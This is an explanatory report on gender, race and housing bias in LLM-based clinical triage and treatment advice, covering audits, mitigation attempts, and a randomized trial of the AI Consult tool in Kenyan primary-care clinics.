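The results for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are consistent with there being no gender bias. Almost all of Gemini's disagreements come from changing the patient's identity. When the researchers gave Gemini the same 499 vignettes twice, its answers differed on only two.

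DeepSeek's urgency levels differed within a pair about as often when the patient's identity was hidden as when it was shown, so most of the differences are probably chance. But when the gender was visible, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman more than twice as often as to the man, and when it was hidden, the differences split evenly. This is good evidence of bias against women in roughly one pair in 23. Nemotron's urgency levels are so unstable that its advice on urgency would be unsafe for anyone.

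Young and Matthews treat any flip rate above 5% as a sign of gender sensitivity, and all five models fail by that standard. The threshold is too low for a model whose answers vary more than that on their own. In another of their checks, replacing a patient's first name with another typical of the same gender and race changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, almost as many as changing the gender did, but the changes didn't favor either direction.

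An average over all complaints and ages would hide most of the variation in this bias. The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.8 to 1. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45, but its ratio rose to 1.66 for middle-aged women and 2.13 for women 65 and older. DeepSeek's ratio was higher for Hispanic and Asian patients (2.79 and 2.47) than for Black patients (1.92).

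According to Young and Matthews, Guerra-Adames and colleagues used an LLM to swap the patient's gender in records of more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital. The same presentation received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as a woman than as a man. Young and Matthews call their own effect much larger, but they are comparing a ratio with a rate. The net shares in the table, 1.7% for Gemini and 4.4% for DeepSeek, are much closer to the Bordeaux figure.

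Race seems to have a smaller effect on urgency. Lee and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania varied sex and race together. Young and Matthews report that the LLMs in that study were more robust than conventional machine-learning models, but showed preferences for some groups in specific clinical situations.

### The mental-health result in other tests

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, published in May 2026, found a similar pattern in OpenEvidence, a literature-based service that hundreds of thousands of US clinicians use each month. The study tested it on 100 emergency cases with 20 identity labels and the same four kinds of question. OpenEvidence's advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but it recommended mental-health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients, compared with 9% when no identity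 was stated. The rate was 22% to 24% for transgender patients and 47% for Black transgender women.

This audit is the most relevant to current practice because it tested a product that clinicians use, not a bare model. It also has the clearest finding of little or no bias, on the three decisions for which emergency medicine has the most explicit rules. According to the paper, grounding answers in the literature may move the disparity elsewhere without removing it. A plausible reason is that the literature reports more mental illness among homeless people, so a tool can find real citations to support screening a homeless patient with a sprained ankle for mental illness.

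However, the mental-health result does not hold for every complaint. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on synthetic cases of dizziness, and the models recommended mental-health referral less often for homeless patients than for patients described neutrally. The researchers wrote 100 cases, each with a neutral version and 33 versions with a patient descriptor. They repeated each version ten times, which addresses a main criticism of the 2024 preprint, and collected 2,040,000 responses in total.

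This is the opposite of the earlier finding, and the two studies shared some researchers. Anxiety is a recognized cause of dizziness, so the models may have recommended referral for many of the neutral cases too, making the rate high enough to fall. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a bias measured on chest pain or back pain will go in the same direction in another clinic.

Biases also differ between models and countries. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested the Chinese models Qwen, Baichuan and Ernie on tasks that included diagnosis and treatment decisions. It found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, with fewer differences by education. Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication. An audit built around US racial categories would miss some of these differences.

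### Names, language and writing style

A note can imply a patient's race or gender without stating it. Bouguettaya and colleagues found that four LLMs changed their treatment recommendations for psychiatric patients when the text stated or implied the patient's race. Outside medicine, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found that LLMs gave worse advice about people whose names suggested they were women or members of a racial minority, and the worst advice about people with Black women's names. Young and Matthews summarize both studies and cite the one on names to support swapping names in their own test.

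Zhang tested less direct clues, including the ambulance described earlier. For each of 32 characteristics, GPT-4o-mini assigned an ESI level to 220 emergency records with a favorable sentence about that characteristic added, with an unfavorable one, or with neither. Two of the characteristics concern communication. One is whether the patient speaks fluent English or needs an interpreter, and the other is whether the patient understands medical information clearly or keeps asking for clarification.

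For three quarters of the characteristics, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. Some sentences moved the level in the same direction whether they were favorable or unfavorable, which suggests the model was responding to the topic more than to the meaning. This resembles the effect of the heterosexual label and is another reason to compare two labels with each other.

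The three-quarters figure probably overstates the bias. Zhang tried to remove clinically relevant details, but some remain. One unfavorable sentence mentions a hospital discharge in the past two weeks, and another mentions a history of depression along with current stress. A careful nurse might well take either into account. The sentences about the interpreter and the questions about instructions are better tests, since neither detail should affect how urgent a patient's condition is.

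Zhang's sentences describe how a patient communicates but do not reproduce the patient's spelling or tone, which a model can encounter directly in a patient's message or a visit transcript. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), a broader safety test of medical LLMs, cites studies in which small changes in wording shifted models' diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Misspelled or hesitant messages could therefore affect the advice too, and people writing in a second language would send more of them. A clinician's note removes the patient's spelling but can introduce the stigmatizing language described earlier.

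### Have the differences shrunk?

The earliest widely cited evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from older models and can't be assumed to describe those on sale today. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, Zack and colleagues reported racial and gender bias in GPT-4 across four clinical uses. Other early tests used even older models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a test in which GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.5% for White patients and up to 62.3% for Black patients.

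But newer models have not clearly done better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their *Nature Medicine* study with GPT-5, using 500 emergency cases that physicians had checked, with 32 identity labels and a control. GPT-5's decisions varied with identity at least as much as GPT-4o's, and seemed worse on several measures. GPT-5 was a much stronger model generally, so this is evidence that greater medical ability does not automatically make advice more consistent between groups.

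Language models can also rely on a patient's identity when they lack other information. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes work by Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, who asked models to interpret medical images that he had withheld. The models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time, using the patient's age, gender and race. For young Black patients with a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 diagnosed sarcoidosis about 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude diagnosed melanoma almost every time a 65-year-old White man asked about a mole. The same problem could occur in a clinic if an attachment failed to load.

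Feier and colleagues, who work for the medical AI company John Snow Labs, reported more reassuring results. They gave eleven models 690 difficult scenarios and scored the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, compared with 0.887 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On questions of equity, changing the patient's demographics amplified errors by 10% to 20%. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, an error rate of 5% would become 5.5% to 6%. Human reviewers also found clinically unjustified changes in advice that the automated scoring had missed, so the true figure could be higher.

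These audits don't show a steady decline in bias. Urgency ratings varied little with race and housing even in 2024, which left little room for improvement, but the very high rates of mental-health screening for homeless patients reappeared in OpenEvidence in 2026. The most recent systems tested are Gemini 3 Flash and OpenEvidence. The leading models of late 2026 are several versions newer, and there seem to be no comparable audits of them yet, so their advice could vary more or less with the patient's identity.

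### Objections to vignette tests

One reasonable objection is that the labels are artificial. Doctors rarely write "high-income patient" in a chart or record the sexual orientation of someone who has hurt his back. A model may treat such a detail as relevant because it was included, as a human reader might. The effect of the heterosexual label supports this objection, which particularly weakens the results on income and sexual orientation.

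The objection is weaker for gender and housing, which real notes often mention. Young and Matthews changed only a first name and the patient's gender, and still found that two models rated women as less urgent. Testers can also make the cases more natural. For *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark used on twelve models, researchers altered the patient's background description along with the label, and a team of reviewers corrected or removed unconvincing versions. However, changing several details makes it harder to know which one mattered.

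Some of the differences may also be medically justified. Depression is more common among homeless people, and a doctor may be right to admit a homeless patient with pneumonia when she would send home a similar patient who had housing. Sex can matter too, because abdominal pain in a woman of 30 may come from an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency. An accurate model would therefore sometimes rate her as more urgent than a man with the same symptoms.

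This defense does not cover the extreme results. In one of the preprint's cases, a 70-year-old with a history of high blood pressure has severe chest pain that spreads to the back, a possible sign of a tear in the aorta. Most of the models added a mental-health assessment if the patient was homeless, Black or transgender, and neither physician saw a reason for it. Omar and colleagues accept that higher rates of depression may explain part of the difference but argue that the size of the increase points to stereotyping. Income is an even clearer test, because ability to pay may affect which scan a patient can get but not which one the patient needs.

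Many audits also have no human comparison. The *Nature Medicine* study had a physician baseline, which is a standard for what each case needed. To learn whether an LLM is more biased than the people it advises, researchers would also have to give clinicians the labeled cases and see how their answers changed. Without that comparison, the bias measured in a model could be smaller or larger than the bias in current practice.

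Indirect evidence suggests that LLMs do not simply copy human bias. Young and Matthews cite Schrader and Lewis's study of matched emergency cases, in which African American patients received less urgent scores and waited longer than White patients. The models in the 2024 preprint gave Black patients slightly more urgent ratings. Among heart attack patients, the survival gap between women and men is widest at younger ages, and women under 50 died in hospital at more than twice the rate of men of the same age. Gemini's bias instead affected older women. A clinician who watches only for the usual human biases could therefore miss the model's.

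A change in advice does not by itself show that a patient was harmed. Young and Matthews say this about their own counts, and Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the *Nature Medicine* study, told Down To Earth that the real-world scale of the problem is unknown. Hospitals cannot estimate it by multiplying these percentages by their number of patients. The Boston vignettes deliberately included many severe cases, with 16.8% at ESI level 1, compared with 5.9% in the hospital's actual records. They also left out what a triage nurse can see, such as how a patient is breathing or whether she can walk.

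A comparison with real outcomes is somewhat reassuring. Young and Matthews checked how many of the patients a model placed at each ESI level had been admitted to hospital. Within each level, admission rates for men and women differed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and by at most 1.3 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore does well on the third kind of fairness described earlier, in which the same result means the same thing for both groups, although it fails the counterfactual test. But clinicians decide whom to admit, so similar admission rates do not prove that men and women were equally ill.

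The same study suggests that inaccurate triage may be a more dangerous fault in these tools than bias. Gemini agreed with the human triage level more often than any other model, but in only 44.3% of cases. It placed 78% of the patients nurses judged to need immediate resuscitation one level lower. Changing the patient's gender altered its answer for far fewer of these patients. When the answer did change, the woman received the less urgent level in 75 pairs and the man in 37.

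## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

No remedy has reduced bias in every model tested, and several made some models less accurate or more biased. A remedy can change the text the model reads, its instructions, the model itself, or what happens to its answer. Hospitals that buy a commercial model can rarely retrain it, so they mostly have to rely on the other three.

### Removing identity from the note

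A hospital can delete the patient's name, gender and race before the note reaches the model. Young and Matthews did this in the triage study described earlier, and also deleted age. In separate runs, they kept these details and changed the model's instructions.

The first figure in each cell below, calculated from their results, is the net share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level. A negative figure means the man got it more often. The figure in brackets is the model's agreement with human triage, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

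| Model | Ordinary instructions | Identity deleted | Told to ignore identity | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% (0.60) | 0.0% (0.58) | 0.6% (0.60) | 0.0% (0.01) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5% (0.46) | 0.0% (0.42) | −4.2% (0.42) | −3.5% (0.27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.4% (0.54) | 0.0% (0.45) | 4.1% (0.51) | 8.6% (0.36) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5% (0.50) | −0.5% (0.46) | 0.8% (0.43) | 0.9% (0.37) |
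| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8% (0.44) | −0.3% (0.21) | −1.0% (0.37) | −3.4% (−0.02) |

Deletion brought the gap close to zero, but that was almost guaranteed because deletion leaves the two versions of each case nearly identical. Both versions contain the same remaining clues in the note, such as a drug that mostly women take, so the test can't show whether the model reacts to them. Zhang's work on proxy variables suggests that such clues can matter.

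Agreement with human triage fell in all five models, slightly for Gemini and by half for Nemotron. Some of the drop probably comes from deleting age, which is medically relevant to urgency. Some of it may not mean worse triage, since the nurses who set the original levels may themselves have underrated the urgency of women's cases.

Deleting the patient's identity from a note also leaves any stigmatizing wording in place. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs notes with the same clinical facts, written in either neutral or stigmatizing language. For example, the neutral version said that a man "still has 10/10 pain", while the stigmatizing version said that he "is insisting" on it. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less intensive care, and the wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated identity.

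In a further test, the most affected model for each of four diseases rewrote the note in neutral language before deciding. This helped less than giving the model more time to reason, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A model that doesn't identify a phrase as hostile will leave it in the rewritten note.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

A hospital can instead keep the identity in the note and tell the model to disregard it. Young and Matthews instructed the models to use only signs of clinical severity. As the table shows, this instruction removed about two thirds of Gemini's bias without reducing its accuracy, but had little effect on DeepSeek, the most biased model.

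GPT-4.1 Nano had almost no gender bias without the instruction, but with it the model rated the man as less urgent in a net 4.2% of pairs. The share of pairs in which the two patients received different urgency levels rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction draws the model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore. They didn't rerun identical cases with the new instruction, so the extra disagreement could also be random variation between runs, but chance alone would not favor one gender so consistently.

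### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Early evidence for this remedy was encouraging. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and several models tuned on medical text. On Q-Pain, a set of pain cases, they compared a plain question, a question with worked examples, and a question with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. The last method usually produced the smallest differences between groups, though it made GPT-4 less fair on chronic cancer pain.

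Part of that improvement may have come from models giving everyone the same answer. With step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemma refused pain relief in fewer than 0.2% of cases, so refusal rates could hardly differ between groups. That is a good result if nearly all the patients needed pain relief. In the triage study, however, Gemini's gender gap disappeared because the model put 93% of cases at the most urgent level, which would make triage useless.

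Poulain and colleagues also found that neither larger models nor medically tuned ones were reliably fairer. The choice of model affected the care of all patients more than it affected the gap between groups. After surgery, for instance, PaLM-2 withheld pain medication from more than 70% of patients and GPT-4 from 2%.

The same pain cases produced different results with newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave them, along with six cases of their own, to 17 models in 24 configurations. None of 1,386 comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence against bias is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids, where an earlier part of the study could not rule out gaps between groups of about 20 percentage points. The share of responses that gave a White man the high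 opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

Tests of step-by-step reasoning in 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found much less bias, and sometimes none, when models reasoned during triage. Young and Matthews found that reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's bias against women and reduced accuracy in all five models. Their instruction made the models list the complaint, the abnormal vital signs and the resources needed, and the models tended to treat each item as a reason for more urgency. A different instruction, or a model trained to reason, might do better.

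Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases. They found ten significant differences between demographic groups when the models received a basic instruction and none when the models were told to reason step by step, which did not reduce accuracy. But they made 96 comparisons for each instruction without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce about five significant differences per instruction. Chance could plausibly explain both results, especially since the comparisons overlap, so the study is only weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces bias.

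### Supplying a guideline

Software can add the relevant clinical guideline to the model's instructions, so that the model applies a stated rule instead of its default tendencies. There seems to be no published test of whether this reduces bias, but some indirect evidence supports the idea. The models that Feier and colleagues tested scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on following guidelines, compared with 0.95 on questions of equity. OpenEvidence, as described earlier, was also most consistent where emergency medicine has explicit rules.

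A guideline helps only if the model correctly identifies when it applies. If the guideline calls for an electrocardiogram for every patient with possible cardiac pain, a woman with an ache between her shoulder blades benefits only if the model classes her ache as possibly cardiac. A bias against women could remain in that classification. An outdated guideline could also do harm by bringing back a race-adjusted formula that the model had stopped using.

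### Retraining on balanced or corrected examples

Developers can train a model further on cases in which every group appears equally often with the same correct answers. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o mini, using difficult cases from a medical journal. The accuracy gap between men and women narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 percentage points. But the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy widened from 6.0 to 7.9 points, and answers for Black patients went from the most accurate to the least accurate.

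Another method is to show the model pairs of answers and train it to produce the better one. In a follow-up study, *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) combined this with distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and reported significantly less bias. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* describes two studies of older clinical language models. In one, extra training examples reduced gender bias without reducing accuracy. In the other, training a model to hide group identity only partly worked.

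Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove bias, because a model's associations don't always match its training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found that 65.6% of the significant associations in ClinicalBERT, an older medical model, contradicted the frequencies in the text. If that also holds for current LLMs, correcting the frequencies would leave much of the bias in place.

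Retraining can also teach a model to ignore differences that matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a study outside medicine, guards against this with a test in which some questions call for equal treatment and others involve a real difference between groups. A medical version of the test would have to include cases like ectopic pregnancy, where treating men and women alike is a mistake.

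### Rerunning each case with another identity

Software can also check every answer as it arrives by changing the patient's identity in a copy of the note, running the model again and warning the clinician if the advice differs. Outside medicine, *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) used altered copies of the input in this way and improved Llama 3 by up to 27 percentage points on standard fairness measures, without retraining.

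In a clinic, most of the warnings could be false. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran identical cases through a clinical agent, an LLM that works through a visit in several steps. It changed its action in 8.7% of comparisons, ranging from 2.2% for transfer to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. They also derived the expected rate of disagreement when identity does matter:

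disagreement = *f* + *d*²

Here *f* is the rate at which the model gives different answers when the same version of a case is rerun, averaged over the two versions, and *d* is how much identity changes the probability of the action. With *f* at 8.7%, a check on 1,000 patients would give 87 warnings even if the model were unbiased. A 10-point bias would add only ten more (0.1² = 0.01), so about nine in ten warnings would still be due to chance.

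Running each version five times and taking the majority answer removed 39% of this noise, but checking one recommendation this way takes ten runs. Voting can also widen a real gap. If a model recommends a test for 60% of men and 40% of women in single runs, taking the majority of five runs changes those rates to 68% and 32%. Majority answers are therefore useful for detecting bias, but it is risky to use them as the advice.

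A check that compares only the final recommendations will also miss bias in the explanation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can give two patients the same answer while adding an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medication. That assumption may influence the clinician or end up in the patient's record.

### When race, sex or ancestry should stay

Removing mentions of a patient's sex could harm a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, who may have an ectopic pregnancy. If software has changed "woman" to "patient", the model may not suggest a pregnancy test and may underestimate her urgency. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* argues that hiding sex and race is reasonable in triage but that diagnosis and treatment may need them, especially sex. That rule seems too broad for triage, because this woman's sex affects how urgently she needs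 care.

With the kidney equation described earlier, the harm came from keeping race in.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones advise asking whether strong evidence supports adjusting for race, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or increase health inequities. The race adjustment for kidney function does badly on the last two criteria, because it was usually justified by a false claim about muscle mass and it delayed care. Applied to sex, the same criteria clearly support telling the model that the patient with abdominal pain is a woman.

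Runquist offers US health-system leaders a separate set of criteria for retaining race or ancestry, and a checklist to use before buying a tool. For testing, Bellibatlu and colleagues list which differences would be clinically defensible for each combination of patient characteristic and decision. They do this before looking at any results, which stops a tester from inventing a medical excuse for a difference after finding it.

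Ancestry is often most useful for deciding what else to measure. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant found mainly in people of Asian ancestry, and US prescribing information advises testing at-risk patients before treatment. A model given the patient's ancestry can suggest the test. Once the result is available, the model should rely on it instead of ancestry.

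### Why a corrected model can still fail

Retraining rewards a model for treating groups equally on the training cases, so the model may learn a response that works only for those cases. If they all concern chest pain, it may learn to recommend an electrocardiogram for everyone with that symptom, which would not reduce bias in the care of a woman with a skin disease. Benkirane and colleagues saw uneven effects of this kind. After retraining, gendered language in the model's explanations almost disappeared in dermatology cases but increased sharply in cases the journal classed as diagnostic.

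A model can also pass a bias test because the test uses a cue that doesn't trigger its bias. When Young and Matthews changed the gender in a case but kept the name, Gemini showed no bias against women. The bias appeared when they changed both. DeepSeek was biased even when only the gender changed. A developer who tested Gemini with gender labels alone would find nothing to correct, although the model could still underrate women in notes that include their names. Developers would learn more by testing a corrected model on a specialty and a type of cue that were not used in the correction.

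Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose a remedy reduces an unjustified gap in advice from 4 percentage points to 1 for 950 patients but raises it from 4 to 20 for the other 50. The average gap falls to just under 2 points, so the remedy appears to have halved the bias, even though the gap for the small group is five times as large as before. A high average can hide failures in single cases too. In the tests by Feier and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a high average but scored zero on at least one scenario.

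With only 50 patients, even a 20-point gap can be hard to distinguish from chance, so finding no significant difference in a small group is weak evidence that the remedy worked there. Invented cases help because testers can write as many for a small group as for a large one.

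## What happened when the tools were tested in real clinics?

Clinicians who used an LLM in real clinics wrote better notes and treatment plans, but a randomized trial of nearly 10,000 patients found no clear benefit to their health. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes independently. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

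Njeri received this advice automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) explains that the tool runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. The software then sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarize clinical guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

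Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the decision.

Penda adjusted the timing and thresholds through testing. It first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also raised so many red alerts for missing details in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the standard. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

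An older version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians used this version. They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) clinicians adopted at least part of it. Before the model gave advice, 547 notes had a safety problem, and the advice made only 118 of them (22%) safer.

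These figures suggest that clinicians followed bad advice more readily than good advice, but they may exaggerate the difference. The researchers rechecked the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the note. A clinician who left the note unchanged could therefore count as having followed harmful advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

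### The 2025 rollout

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results from March 1 onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

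| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 8.8 |
| Tests | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

The software may not account for all of the improvement. Treatment errors fell by only 4% during the first month, which could be chance. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. (The software recorded alerts for the comparison group without displaying them.) Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

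The physicians also judged only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some patients may have received the same care but had a fuller record of it. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

OpenAI had a stake in the result. It makes the model, paid for the study, employed seven of the authors, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting.

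The study found no clear effect on patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Penda's safety reports include two deaths that the tool might have helped prevent. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The model recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not display reliably at the time.

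### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports a more rigorous test. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the background version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would apply it to later patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or reporting.

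The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event.

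Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the tool group had slightly more failures.

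The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups drew on the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients are sicker, the tool group can look worse even if the tool helps at every clinic.

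| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Here the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with it, because three quarters of the patients treated with the tool attend the riskier clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion, and the trial's statistical model did roughly that. It also allowed for differences between clinical officers, so that a few officers with many failures would not dominate the result.

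The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is based on only 196 failures. The estimated effect was favorable in 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would provide, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group went into hospital or died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

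### Better notes, but similar prescriptions

The expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) treats these odds ratios as ratios of probabilities when it describes clinicians as "about 70% more likely" to do these things well. If 60% of treatment plans were appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise the share to about 72%.

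According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the panel did not know which clinicians had the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

The results for particular conditions support that caution.

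| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Malaria drug prescribed without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
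| Patient identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it was unfavorable to the tool (odds ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had already recognized some of these patients as having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk category. But about as many patients were diagnosed with the tool (32) as without it (33), which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for the number. If the comparisons were independent and the tool had no effect, at least one result this extreme would appear about a fifth of the time.

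The tool seemed to save some money. Antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the tool group after adjustment, and running the model cost 4 cents per patient. The 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the software. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay seen in the rollout mostly disappeared.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

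The panel reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts. It rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so and 4.0% neutral. It rated the remaining 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category.

These ratings cover only cases in which the model raised an alarm, so they don't show how often it missed a problem. The 2025 rollout gives some idea. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's final color for treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% where its final color for diagnosis was green. A green checkmark is therefore weak reassurance, although errors were more common after yellow and most common after red.

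Clinicians followed the advice in the red alerts fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged only 28.4% of their decisions justified. Outright rejection can't explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions, because clinicians rejected the advice in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

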